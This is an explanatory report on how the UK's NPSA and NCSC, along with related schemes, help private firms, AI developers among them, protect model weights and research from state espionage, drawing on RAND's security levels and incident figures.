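# How states outside the United States protect strategically important private firms from espionage, and what suits AI developers

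## What protective security is and why states offer it to private firms

Foreign intelligence services spy on private companies as well as on governments. A company may hold a chip design, a drug formula or a trained AI model that another state would rather take than develop, and it may be a small firm with no experience of espionage. On 13 October 2026, in his annual public speech on threats, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, the UK's domestic security service, told technology start-ups to "expect to be spied on by foreign actors and sort your cybersecurity" (reported in Koopman, 2026, *'Expect to be spied on'*). Several states outside the United States run agencies that help firms protect themselves, through measures ranging from free leaflets to legally binding orders.

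The British term for the danger is a *state threat*: hostile action by a foreign government short of war, such as espionage, theft of technology or sabotage. Khanna (2026), in *AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head*, reported a fourfold increase in threats from hostile states such as Russia, Iran and China. MI5 now puts more resources into countering them than it did during the Cold War, according to The News International's *MI5 intelligence chief Ken McCallum issues stark warning over threats facing UK* (2026), so part of the increase may come from MI5 looking harder. Governments have expelled 1,000 Russian officials from embassies since the invasion of Ukraine, and McCallum says Russia now has to rely on volunteers and criminals, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). A firm watching for spies posing as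 diplomats would miss these people.

### Buildings, people and networks

*Protective security* means measures that make an organisation harder to spy on, steal from or sabotage. Physical security covers doors, guards, locked server rooms and searches for hidden devices. Personnel security covers whom the firm hires, what each person may see, and how colleagues would notice an *insider*, someone who misuses legitimate access, whether for a foreign state or alone. Cyber security covers networks, accounts, software and logs of who did what.

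McCallum's sentence to start-ups mentions only the cyber part of protective security. A criminal case from the following month suggests why a firm needs the other parts too. On 18 November 2026 US prosecutors announced charges against a 25-year-old Russian national over the surveillance of staff at Palantir, an American software and defence company. *The Cold War has come to Silicon Valley* (Durns, 2026) recounts the allegations that the man sat in coffee shops that Palantir employees use, tried to photograph their screens, and followed one employee for nearly 30 miles. He also allegedly had instructions to leave a laptop near the company's premises so that accomplices could operate it remotely and try to collect information from employees nearby. The FBI recovered a notebook with ten handwritten addresses of employees and an assessment of their strengths and weaknesses.

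No court has ruled on these charges. But almost nothing in the alleged scheme required breaking into Palantir's network, and notes on an employee's weaknesses look like preparation for recruiting or pressuring that person. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND, likewise includes bribery, extortion, planted job candidates and armed break-ins among 38 ways to steal an AI model. The report warns that extra spending against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap in the defence against another.

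### Who helps, and in what ways

Four kinds of public body help protect firms from espionage. A domestic security service investigates foreign spies on home soil and may learn before a firm does that a hostile state is trying to recruit its engineers. *Unpacking MI5's Warning on a 'New Era' of Security Threats* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) describes Britain's MI5 as a domestic security and counterintelligence agency. A signals intelligence agency, such as Britain's GCHQ, intercepts foreign communications and can sometimes see an attack from the attacker's side. A civilian cyber agency, such as Israel's National Cyber Directorate, is separate from the intelligence services, takes reports of incidents and issues warnings. A regulator supervises an industry under a statute and can inspect firms, demand documents and impose fines, but it seldom has secret intelligence of its own.

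In practice, these types of agency overlap. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre does most of the work of a civilian cyber agency but is part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. A government can also name a body as its *technical authority* in some area, making it the official source of security standards and advice there, without giving it any power to enforce them. These differences affect what agencies and firms tell each other. An intelligence agency may have information it cannot share, and a firm may hesitate to report a break-in to a regulator that can fine it.

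The help itself comes in five forms. Imagine a start-up that trains AI models on servers in a leased data centre.

1. *Advice.* An agency explains what to do, and the firm may ignore it. The start-up downloads a guide that says to remove old accounts. The UK's Secure Innovation campaign for young technology companies works this way, as does the guidance on AI-powered attacks to which RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* directs readers.
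2. *Assessment of a firm's defences.* Officials, or testers working to their standard, examine this particular firm. They discover that eleven former contractors can still log in to the start-up's servers. The start-up now has a finding about itself instead of a general rule, but it must still close the accounts.
3. *Operational defence.* The agency itself detects, blocks or responds to an attack. It sees someone abroad using one of those old accounts at three in the morning, cuts off the attacker's connection and helps the start-up clear the intruder out.
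4. *Vetting and site control.* The state checks people, or sets conditions for entering a place. *Vetting* is a state's background check on a person before that person may see sensitive material or enter a sensitive site. The start-up wants to hire a server administrator, and the check turns up a link to a foreign service that no private screening company could have found. Blocking a connection would not have dealt with someone who has a key to the room.
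5. *Binding directions.* A public authority orders the firm to carry out a security measure, and the law obliges it to comply. The start-up has to remove a certain supplier's equipment by June, whether or not it agrees that the equipment is dangerous.

States combine these forms in practice. For example, a law may require a firm to accept an assessment, and a defence contract may require it to accept vetting. A binding direction differs from the other forms because the firm can neither decline it nor leave the arrangement that produced it. RAND describes a similar range in separate work on how governments could get AI developers to meet security standards. The options run from a government enforcing standards on the developers of high-risk models to developers regulating themselves while the government contributes standards, intelligence and technical expertise.

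### Why a firm spends too little on its own

The economic case for state help is that a firm bears the burden of its own security but only part of the harm from a theft. The firm pays for guards and puts up with slower hiring and awkward login procedures. If a foreign state steals the technology anyway, the firm loses sales, but its country may also lose a military or industrial lead, and its allies may have to face whoever now has the technology.

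Suppose, for illustration, that a theft would cost a firm £50 million and everyone else £450 million. A measure that lowers the chance of theft by ten percentage points is then worth £5 million to the firm and £50 million to the firm and everyone else combined. If the measure costs £8 million, a firm that considers only its own losses will not buy it, although the total benefit is about six times the price. Such a firm would reject the measure at any price between £5 million and £50 million, even though the total benefit would exceed the price.

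The theft of AI models could cause large losses beyond the firms that develop them. *Securing AI Model Weights* distinguishes the commercial motive for protecting a model, which has always existed, from the public interest, which grows as models become important to national security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) similarly says that theft can imperil a developer's business and also erase years of a country's technological advantage. An opinion article in The Cipher Brief, *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, adds that China could use stolen American models for military purposes, or distil them into cheap products that undercut the original developers. It also cites an FBI estimate that Chinese espionage and theft of intellectual property cost US companies nearly $600 billion a year. That estimate gives the argument only limited support because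 it counts companies' own losses, which they already have a motive to prevent. The case for state help depends on the losses that fall on others, and their size remains a matter of judgement.

One objection is that taxpayers shouldn't have to help a firm that already has strong reasons to protect itself. Training a leading AI model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and a developer whose value sits in a few files could lose everything if they were stolen, so it should hardly need the government to tell it to secure them.

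The public has little reason to pay to protect a rich firm from ordinary thieves. It has more reason when the thief is a state, because the firm can lose no more than it is worth, however much damage the theft does to others. A foreign army that steals a model may never compete for the firm's customers, so the firm might barely feel the loss. Strong security also slows research, and a developer that accepts the delay alone falls behind rivals that do not.

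Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, had a very strong commercial motive to protect them, but the security standard it set for some of them was not meant to stop the attackers that most worry governments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes this standard, which covered criminal groups, corporate spies, employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. It left out states that devise new attacks for a chosen target, though Anthropic expected to need a higher standard later. The models of the time may not have justified more spending, so this does not prove that Anthropic spent too little.

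Even a firm with enough money cannot buy a security service's files on a job applicant, or a warning drawn from an intercepted message. The Cipher Brief's article bases its case mainly on companies' lack of the government's tools, legal authorities and resources for countering other states.

There is little evidence of actual losses. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. It also found that security varied across the industry and that some developers had made no public security commitments. The lack of confirmed thefts is only mildly reassuring, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed for its 2024 work said that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

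### Model weights and RAND's five levels

*Model weights* are the trained numbers that hold an AI model's abilities. They are unusually valuable to steal because whoever copies them can run the model without paying to train it. RAND cited a reported training cost of $78 million for GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A thief with the weights would need only the model's basic design and computing power, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The weights fill terabytes, which helps the defender because an unauthorised copy takes time and may attract notice. Guarding a copy achieves nothing if the model is an *open-weight model*, whose developer publishes the weights for anyone to download.

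A rival can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means sending the model a great many queries and training its own model on the answers. *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies* summarises a September 2026 advisory in which the US National Security Agency and two partner agencies warned that Chinese companies were doing this to American developers on an industrial scale. Site and network security do not prevent distillation, because the queries arrive through the service that the developer sells.

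In 2024, RAND introduced the scale that most later writing on the theft of model weights uses. Each *weight security level*, from SL1 to SL5, corresponds to the strongest class of attacker that a developer could probably keep out.

| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | A measure new at this level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login |
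| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | No copies of the weights on local devices |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million; or one employee with access | Access only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Leading state services on standard operations | 100 people, one year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave |
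| SL5 | The most capable states on top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND defined SL1 to SL4 by what a system "can likely thwart", but used weaker wording for SL5, which it defined by what a system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart". The whole scale is based on structured expert judgement. RAND interviewed 32 people from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and experts scored how feasible each attack was for each class of attacker. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed completely about the top of the scale. Some thought the SL3 measures would keep out everyone, while others thought no system would seriously hinder the most capable states.

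*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), another RAND study, keeps the earlier scale's five levels, renames them WSL1 to WSL5, and adds a parallel set for algorithmic insights, meaning the techniques and know-how that make models better. Personnel security matters more for insights than for weights, because a researcher can give away an insight in a short conversation. A developer might reasonably aim for level 4 on its weights and level 2 on its insights.

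*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out specific controls for SL5, the top security level. A non-profit task force that included security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI published the draft in March 2026. Development would happen on a network with no outside connection. The model weights would sit in enclaves within that network, each inside a single building, and a physical cap on bandwidth would limit how much data could leave even if every other defence failed. The task force wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and the first draft concentrates on requirements that take years to arrange, such as buildings and hardware.

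In 2024 RAND wrote that SL5 was "currently not possible" and that a firm would likely need help from the national security community to implement the full set of measures. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, published in August 2026, revises part of that verdict. It presents a design for SL5 facilities that run finished models and concludes that they can be built today with proven technology. These facilities would operate under severe restrictions, including limited connectivity, fixed software and little physical access. The restrictions might suit an emergency service, but a developer that retrains and alters its models every week could not work under them.

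Personnel security seems to be the harder problem. Thiergart and colleagues propose five tiers of staff checks, which they describe as the closest that private firms can feasibly get to government clearance. They leave open whether private checks can be enough, or whether developers will need classified contracts, shared intelligence or new legal powers. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting among the measures at their top two levels, and say that developers might be unable to implement some of those measures without government help. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) also says that companies may need help from their state's intelligence and security agencies at the high end of SL4 and at SL5.

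All of these are forecasts, and nobody has tested one by trying to reach SL5 alone. RAND thought in 2024 that a firm would likely need government help, while the later works say only that it may. Only a state holds much of what a firm acting alone would lack, such as records on individuals and knowledge of who is attacking. The draft SL5 standard takes its building rules from the US intelligence community and its list of controls from a US standards agency, so a developer in London or Tel Aviv that wanted to follow it would have to look for equivalents at home.

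## The UK's National Protective Security Authority: advice without powers

The National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), part of MI5, is the UK's technical authority for physical and personnel security. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has the same role for cyber security. NPSA can advise a developer in London on how to screen an applicant or protect a server room, and it works with some firms in person, but it cannot make any firm follow its advice.

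### A remit beyond infrastructure

NPSA replaced the Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure (CPNI) on 13 March 2023. CPNI dated from 2007 and dealt mainly with terrorist threats to critical infrastructure, meaning assets such as power, water and telecoms that a state lists as vital. But a foreign state that wants a new chip design may find it at a ten-person company that is not on any such list. NPSA says that theft by other states now threatens British science and technology as much as terrorism threatens infrastructure and public places. The Home Office's launch statement, *National Protective Security Authority begins work* (2023), therefore included start-ups and universities among the organisations that NPSA would advise. NPSA also kept CPNI's counter-terrorism work.

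The wider remit also affected how NPSA gives advice. NPSA wanted to reach ten times as many customers by 2025 as it had at launch, which would be hard through personal visits. It delivers most of its advice through campaigns and online guidance, some of it for readers who know nothing about security.

NPSA has the same legal basis as MI5, the *Security Service Act 1989*. Two of MI5's functions under the Act are relevant to private firms. It protects national security, particularly against espionage, terrorism and sabotage, and it safeguards the UK's economic well-being against threats from people outside the British Islands. Advising a start-up on how to resist foreign spies fits under either function, but neither comes with a power to inspect a firm, fine it or order it to do anything.

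The Act also restricts what MI5 can tell firms. The head of MI5 must ensure that it discloses information only as far as necessary for its functions, for dealing with serious crime or for criminal proceedings. Nobody may use MI5's information to decide whether to hire or keep an employee, except under provisions that a government minister has approved. The start-up that wanted to hire a server administrator could not just ask NPSA whether MI5 had a file on the applicant. The applicant would need to go through state vetting, which is open only to some roles.

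Firms are probably more candid with NPSA than they would be with a regulator, because NPSA has no powers over them. But this also means a firm with poor security and no interest in improving it can ignore NPSA.

### What any firm can read, and what selected firms get

Much of NPSA's help is open to everyone. NPSA publishes a booklet for founders on protecting a young technology company, and another for investors on what to look for before putting money into one. Its app, Think Before You Link, helps employees avoid spies who pose as recruiters or business contacts on professional networking sites.

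NPSA's guidance draws on MI5's secret intelligence. But foreign intelligence services can download its booklets too, so NPSA can't say much in them about current operations or about which companies a particular state is targeting. It can tell a company more in a private conversation.

NPSA holds such conversations with a smaller group. In November 2025 the government announced a £130 million investment for the following year in resilience against state threats. Part of this would fund NPSA's and the NCSC's work with "our most critical businesses" on protecting their intellectual property, according to Westminster Brief's *China Espionage*. Intelligence chiefs also brief whole sectors in private. In February 2026 the heads of MI5 and the NCSC briefed the leaders of more than 70 universities, according to *MI5 issues major warning to British universities over threat from China* (Donaldson,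 2026).

A firm outside these groups may struggle to work out which public body to consult. To address this, the government has created the Economic Security Advisory Service, led by the business department. The new service brings together guidance from NPSA, the NCSC and the Intellectual Property Office, and runs roundtables where businesses can raise problems with officials. According to Innovate UK's *Secure Innovation Security Reviews*, it is for UK businesses of any size, sector or location. The service makes existing advice easier to find, but firms can still disregard it.

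### Personnel security, from the job description to the last day

NPSA's advice on personnel security covers a person's whole time at a firm, and it starts before the firm has chosen whom to hire. The first step is a role-based risk assessment, in which the firm asks what harm someone in each job could do by misusing their access. Suppose the start-up has 40 employees. It might find that three administrators can copy the model weights, that a dozen researchers know the training methods, and that the sales staff have access to neither. It can then concentrate its checks on those 15 people. It might also decide that only one person needs access to the weights.

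The next step is pre-employment screening, in which the firm confirms that applicants are who they claim to be and have done what they claim to have done. Generative AI tools have made this harder. In *Artificial Intelligence and Protective Security* (2025), NPSA warns that they can write a convincing application in the style an employer prefers, forge supporting documents, and feed a candidate answers during a remote interview. Firms can use AI screening services too, but NPSA wants these to supplement its ordinary screening practice, not replace it.

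NPSA also states that proper screening will detect fraudulent applications, which seems overstated. A foreign intelligence service can send an applicant with a real degree and career, and screening for false claims will not catch someone who has lied only about whom they work for.

Screening before hiring cannot catch someone whom a foreign state recruits after they join, so NPSA also advises continuing checks. These include conversations with managers, such as regular progress reviews, and technical monitoring. Monitoring software can model normal activity on a firm's systems and flag departures from it. If an administrator who usually moves a few gigabytes a day copies a terabyte one night, someone should investigate that night. NPSA expects such tools to become capable of acting on their own when they detect something. It warns that staff may come to trust a tool that usually performs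 well, and may lose the skills they would need if it failed.

Colleagues can notice things that software misses, so staff also need a way to report concerns. They have to know whom to tell and believe that an honest report won't ruin an innocent person's career. They should also be able to report approaches made to them, such as a message from an unfamiliar recruiter offering an engineer generous pay for a short paper on how the company trains its models. In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the US, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that Chinese spies were aggressively using online job platforms to recruit people with sensitive access. China's embassy in London called the warning "entirely fabricated", according to AsiaOne's *UK accuses China of using academics to spy on AI* (2026).

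The last step comes when someone leaves. The firm closes their accounts that day, takes back their pass and laptop, and reminds them which duties of confidence continue. This would have cut off the eleven former contractors who could still log in to the start-up's servers. It costs a small firm almost nothing, whereas continuous monitoring costs money and may annoy the researchers the firm most wants to keep.

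In July 2025, the government published NPSA figures in *New backing for small businesses to protect their intellectual property* showing that 55% of companies do not screen new staff before employing them and 39% have only one protective security or cyber measure in place. The government did not say which companies these were, so the figures are a rough guide at best.

### Trusted Research and MI5's espionage alerts

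Young AI companies often grow out of university research and keep working with academics, so a foreign state can sometimes learn what it wants without approaching the company. NPSA's Trusted Research guidance, which dates from 2019, is for universities and researchers who collaborate with foreign partners. It is hard for outsiders to judge how closely universities follow it. Many of the people whom the higher-education think tank HEPI (2022) interviewed about national security and research asked to remain anonymous because the subject was so sensitive.

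Guidance of this kind describes a type of risk, and readers must work out whether a particular partner presents it, whereas an espionage alert names the partner. In 2022, MI5 issued an alert accusing a London lawyer of political interference in coordination with a Chinese Communist Party department, according to UNB, a Bangladeshi news agency. In November 2025, MI5 warned members of Parliament that Chinese agents were posing as headhunters and companies to collect information from them.

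On 30 September 2026 MI5 published an alert to the general public on its own authority for the first time, about the China General Technology Research Institute (CGTRI), also known as the China Academy of General Technology. MI5 said that CGTRI had "very strong ties" to the Ministry of State Security, China's civilian intelligence service, and that its main purpose was to fund research that improved the ministry's ability to spy. More than 100 UK-linked academics had contributed to its projects, on subjects including AI, cybersecurity, covert communications and steganography (hiding messages inside ordinary files or objects).

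China's embassy called the allegations "imaginary and purely fabricated", lodged a formal protest and urged British intelligence to stop undermining research cooperation. Outsiders can't easily check MI5's claims about who is behind CGTRI, because those claims presumably rest on secret intelligence. MI5 did not accuse the academics of spying. It accepted that many had worked with CGTRI in good faith, and that some may not have known where their funding came from.

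MI5 advised universities to review current or planned work with CGTRI immediately. This was only advice, but the alert also had a legal effect. Section 3 of the National Security Act 2023 makes it a crime to act in a way that one knows, or *ought reasonably to know*, is likely to give material help to a foreign intelligence service. Before 30 September, an academic could plausibly have claimed not to know about CGTRI's connections. Wonkhe's *Espionage alert sees MI5 take an interest in Chinese research collaboration* (2026) points out that anyone doing CGTRI-funded research ought to know about them now. The alert also drew attention to section 17, which covers taking a material benefit from a foreign intelligence service, as Stan (2026) explained in *'Imaginary and purely fabricated'*. MI5 told academics who continued CGTRI-funded research to take their own legal advice.

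So MI5 cannot order anyone to end a collaboration, but by publishing what it knows, it can put anyone who continues at risk of prosecution. The same reasoning would seem to apply to a company whose researchers join a CGTRI-funded project. However, publication has this effect only for the organisations MI5 names, and a foreign intelligence service can set up another one.

It also depends on being able to trace funding. Wonkhe notes that the UK has no national database of international research collaborations, and that universities find it very hard to discover who ultimately funds their overseas partners. Previously, the security services had usually spoken privately to university leaders, and Wonkhe reads the unusual publicity as a sign that this had not worked well enough. That reading seems fair, given that more than 100 academics were already involved.

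### Secure Innovation and its Security Reviews

NPSA's main campaign for technology companies is Secure Innovation. It began as a British project, since the Home Office listed it among successful existing campaigns in March 2023, before the Five Eyes agencies announced five principles of secure innovation at an FBI-hosted summit that October. Ken McCallum of MI5 said there that an estimated 10,000 British businesses were at risk, particularly in AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology, according to Fudzilla's *Chinese spooks use LinkedIn to nick Brit tech*. On 28 October 2024, the five countries launched Secure Innovation as shared security advice for technology start-ups. NPSA and the NCSC deliver the joint campaign in the UK, according to NPSA's *Secure Innovation*.

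The campaign began with published guidance for founders and investors. After a pilot in 2023, the government added Security Reviews in July 2025, at first for up to 500 firms. In a review, an approved professional visits the company and assesses its security. The current round opened on 23 October 2026 and runs until 31 January 2027, with over 300 grants available. The government plans to continue the scheme to 2029 and support up to 1,000 firms in total.

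The start-up with 40 employees could apply. A firm must be a UK-registered and trading business with fewer than 250 people, and it must work in certain priority industries or in one of the sensitive areas covered by the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which include AI. It must agree to complete the whole process and to put staff time, and possibly money, into its security. It must also have stayed within a limit on other state subsidies, which is £315,000 over three years for most firms. Innovate UK, the government's innovation agency, assesses the applications and awards grants to successful applicants in the order they applied, so a company with a dangerous or very valuable technology has no priority over one that applied sooner.

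Once Innovate UK accepts the start-up, it sends a list of approved reviewers. They are chartered security professionals, members of a register of security engineers and specialists, or NCSC-approved cyber advisers. All have trained on a framework that NPSA and the NCSC wrote, and passed a test on it. The start-up picks one, preferably within a week. Innovate UK discourages firms from asking reviewers to compete for the job, because every reviewer does the same review.

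The start-up then works through a preparatory action plan, and the reviewer comes to its premises. The review covers six areas:

- how the firm governs its security
- its security culture
- risk management
- cyber security
- suppliers and partnerships
- how it would handle an incident

Personnel security has no separate heading, but the government says a reviewer might, for example, recommend stronger checks on prospective employees. The reviewer does not try to break in. A firm that wants a test attack on its network must hire a testing company separately, and NPSA doesn't recommend such tests for physical and personnel security.

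The reviewer writes a report with recommendations for the start-up. The start-up reads it and signs it off, and the reviewer submits it to Innovate UK. Selected officials there and at the business department, NPSA and the NCSC may see it. Six months later the reviewer contacts the start-up to find out what has improved. Nobody audits the result, and the start-up receives no certificate or logo, though it may tell customers and investors that it has had a review.

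Each review costs £3,000 including VAT. The state pays £2,500 of this and the firm pays £500. The firm also gets a £300 voucher towards Cyber Essentials, a basic cyber security certificate. If 1,000 firms take part, the state's share of the fees comes to:

1,000 × £2,500 = £2.5 million

The vouchers would total £300,000 if every firm used one. None of the £2.5 million pays for security measures, so a start-up has to pay for any the reviewer recommends, such as a new access system or a part-time security manager.

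This is a small programme. On McCallum's estimate of 10,000 businesses at risk, 1,000 reviews would reach at most one in ten. The £3,000 for each review probably buys no more than a few days of a professional's time. That may be enough to find the kinds of faults a young company is likely to have, such as old accounts, unlocked rooms and the lack of an incident plan.

Innovate UK says the purpose is deterrence. It reasons that foreign states weigh the benefits of a theft against the risks, so a firm that is harder to steal from, and more likely to notice a theft, is a less attractive target. This argument is persuasive when a foreign service can choose among a dozen similar start-ups, but much less so when it wants one particular AI model. Following the recommendations of a £3,000 review will not enable any firm to stop an operation at the top of RAND's scale.

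### Evidence on whether firms act

The published evidence on the reviews comes from the 2023 pilot. According to a UK government press release, 98% of participants said afterwards that they knew enough to identify the security threats to their business, and the same proportion committed to taking further action. The government did not say how many participants there were or compare them with firms that had not had a review. The answers also record only what firms felt and intended just after receiving help, and many firms that intend to improve their security will not do so. The same press release quotes Dan Jarvis, the security minister, as saying that 98% of businesses *lack* the knowledge to identify threats. He may have been referring to another survey, but this looks more like a misstatement of the pilot's result.

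The scheme does collect better evidence. Firms fill in questionnaires about their security, and officials plan to use these and the six-month follow-ups to assess changes in behaviour. Even good results would need some caution, because firms have to apply and pay £500. Those that take part probably care more about security than most, and some would have improved without a review. Nobody seems to have published a study comparing them with similar firms outside the scheme. NPSA's own target of ten times as many customers would not show the effect of its advice either, since it counts the organisations NPSA reaches and not what they do afterwards.

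In July 2023 Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the intelligence agencies, criticised the government's wider response to China. Its report found that the government and the security community had been slow to counter the threat, and that short-term or acute threats still dominated their work, according to Civil Service World's *China 'targeting current and former civil servants', ministers admit*. CPNI's long focus on terrorism fits the second finding.

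The prime minister's first reply, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Intelligence and Security Committee Report* (2023), cited the creation of NPSA four months earlier as a step the government had already taken. NPSA would offer start-ups and universities training and advice on improving their security. The formal reply, *Government response to the ISC China report* (2023), followed in September. Part of it described how the state rechecks people with security clearance throughout their careers, which does not help private firms whose employees have no clearance.

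The creation of NPSA was a reasonable response to the charge of neglect, because it gave start-ups and universities official advice, which had previously concentrated on infrastructure. It was a weaker response to the criticism about speed, since more than two years after the launch, over half of companies were still hiring people without screening them first, according to NPSA's own figures.

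## The UK's National Cyber Security Centre: warnings, blocking and incident response

The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is NPSA's counterpart for networks and software. Like NPSA, it publishes advice, but it also warns firms of possible break-ins, blocks some attacks automatically and helps the victims of serious ones. The government created it in 2016 as part of GCHQ, which gives it access to secret intelligence about attackers. However, GCHQ's own spying can depend on software flaws that the NCSC would want firms to fix.

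Like NPSA, the NCSC is not a regulator and cannot fine a firm or order it to fix a fault. Other bodies enforce the UK's cyber laws. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, now before Parliament, would update those laws.

### Guidance, certificates and tests

Anyone can read the NCSC's guidance. For example, *Preparing for a 'vulnerability patch wave'* (2026) tells organisations to get ready for a flood of software updates, and *Disruptive cyber attacks* covers how to recover from an attack and prepare for the next. The NCSC also publishes threat assessments such as *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (2026), which combine classified intelligence with industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, so a start-up can benefit from the intelligence without seeing it.

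Advice on ordinary maintenance can prevent many attacks. In large organisations, 88% of incidents began with attackers exploiting a public-facing application, sending phishing messages, misusing a valid account or exploiting a remote service, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). Even state-backed hackers often get in through flaws that a firm could already have patched, according to *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026).

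A firm can show that it has basic security in place by applying for Cyber Essentials, a certificate that requires five kinds of control: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on user accounts and protection against malware. The firm answers a questionnaire, and an assessor checks the answers. For the higher level, Cyber Essentials Plus, an assessor also tests the firm's systems. The start-up whose servers still have accounts for eleven former contractors would have to close those accounts to meet the standard.

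Certifiers awarded 61,430 certificates in the year to June 2026, about three-quarters of them at the basic level, according to DSIT's *DCMS cyber security newsletter* (2026). Since November, a 75% discount has let small and medium-sized firms pay £80 to £125 plus VAT, which implies a full price of about £320 to £500.

The government calls the Cyber Essentials scheme highly effective. Its most striking evidence is that businesses with the certificate are 92% less likely to claim on their cyber insurance, according to the NCSC's annual review (NCSC, 2024).

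But firms choose to join this scheme, as they do the Security Reviews, so those with certificates might have made few claims even without them. A better test would be to subsidise certification for a randomly chosen half of the firms that want it, then compare the two halves a few years later.

Insurance claims are also a poor measure of protection against spies, because a firm that never notices a foreign state copying its model weights will not make a claim.

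The start-up can hire a penetration tester, a professional who attacks a system with the owner's permission, to find out whether a skilled attacker could get in, which Cyber Essentials doesn't show. The NCSC assesses some commercial security companies and lists those that meet its standards, so the start-up doesn't have to judge their competence alone. The start-up still pays for the test and decides what it covers. It could leave out the servers that hold its weights, which would make the result nearly useless against the threat that should worry it most.

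### From a suspicious connection to a warning

Early Warning is a free NCSC service that notifies UK organisations of malicious activity on their networks. It matches data about attacks to the internet addresses that belong to each member. If a laptop in a start-up's office picked up malware and contacted a server abroad that a spy group uses to control infected machines, the service could alert the start-up, provided the contact appears in that data.

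1. The start-up has already registered its domain names and public internet addresses with the service, and named someone to receive alerts.
2. The NCSC collects data on malicious activity from its own sources and from outside ones. One set of data records which addresses have contacted the spy group's server.
3. Software compares those addresses with the register and finds one that belongs to the start-up.
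4. The service notifies the start-up's contact of the address, the time and the suspected type of activity.
5. The start-up's security team searches its own logs for the machine that was using the address, disconnects it and tries to establish what the intruder took.

The NCSC's part ends at the fourth step. The start-up may never identify the laptop if it keeps no logs, and it may not see the alert at all if its contact has left the company.

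The NCSC's warnings also depend on matching signs of an attack to registered addresses. The start-up leases space in a data centre, and its servers may use addresses that belong to the landlord. Unless someone has registered those addresses, a warning about the servers may never reach the start-up. An intruder who logs in with a former contractor's password, from an address that nobody has linked to an attack, may not trigger an alert.

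### Blocking attacks automatically

Early Warning belongs to a group of services called Active Cyber Defence, through which the NCSC tries to stop large numbers of common attacks. One of these services uses the domain name system, which computers use to look up the numerical address behind a website's name. When someone clicks on a link to a known malicious site, the service withholds the address, so the computer doesn't connect. The NCSC provides this service mainly to public bodies. It also asks hosting companies to take down malicious sites, which protects everyone who might have visited them.

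A private firm therefore benefits mostly indirectly. A fake login page might disappear before the start-up's sales manager sees it, without the start-up doing anything. This is operational defence, but it happens outside the firm's network and works best against attackers who reuse the same sites on thousands of victims. A foreign intelligence service that wants one developer's weights can set up a new site for that developer alone, and no blocklist will include it until someone discovers it. On RAND's scale, automatic blocking probably helps most against attackers at SL1 and SL2.

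### Help during an incident

A firm can report an attack to the NCSC, but the NCSC gives direct support in only a minority of cases. In the year to August 2026 it received 1,831 reports, and 337 of those incidents needed its support. It classed 80 as nationally significant. Insurance Times defines such an attack as one that seriously affects a large organisation or local or wider government, or that poses a considerable risk to central government or essential services.

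In a serious case, the NCSC can advise on what the attacker is doing, share relevant intelligence and coordinate the response across government. The firm usually hires a commercial company to search its machines, remove the intruder and rebuild its systems. The NCSC keeps a list of companies that meet its standards for this work. The police handle any criminal investigation. The firm's managers still have to decide whether to shut down a service, what to tell customers and when it is safe to reconnect.

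The definition seems a poor fit for AI developers. A company of 40 people is not a large organisation, and the theft of its model weights would not interrupt the power supply or close a hospital. The theft might not count as nationally significant at the time, even if a hostile army later used the model. The NCSC does have discretion to help, since 257 of the 337 incidents it supported fell below the threshold, but a small developer could not count on a team from GCHQ.

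### What the incident figures can show

Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025) gives the figures for the previous year, in which the NCSC recorded more than twice as many nationally significant incidents.

| | Year to August 2025 | Year to August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reports received | 1,727 | 1,831 |
| Incidents needing NCSC support | 429 | 337 |
| Nationally significant incidents | 204 | 80 |

Reports rose by 6%, while nationally significant incidents fell by 61%. Better defences may not explain the fall, because the lower figure is hard to reconcile with what the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, said during the year. In April 2026 he told a conference in Glasgow that the centre was handling four nationally significant incidents a week, and that the rate had held fairly steady since October, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency handling four major incidents a week* (2026). At four a week,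 there would have been about 130 between the start of September and his speech, but the count for the whole year was 80.

The NCSC may have changed how it classifies incidents, or Horne may have been repeating a rate from the previous year. Both explanations are guesses, but either seems more likely than a sudden improvement in British security.

Even a consistent count of incidents would be a poor measure of how well the NCSC does its job. The number depends on how often attackers try, how many attacks victims notice, how many they report and what the NCSC counts as an incident. *Joseph Jarnecki responds to the National Cyber Security Centre's annual review* (2025) cites a 50% rise in the most serious incidents as a reason to doubt that UK strategy was working fast enough, but the rise might have been larger without the NCSC.

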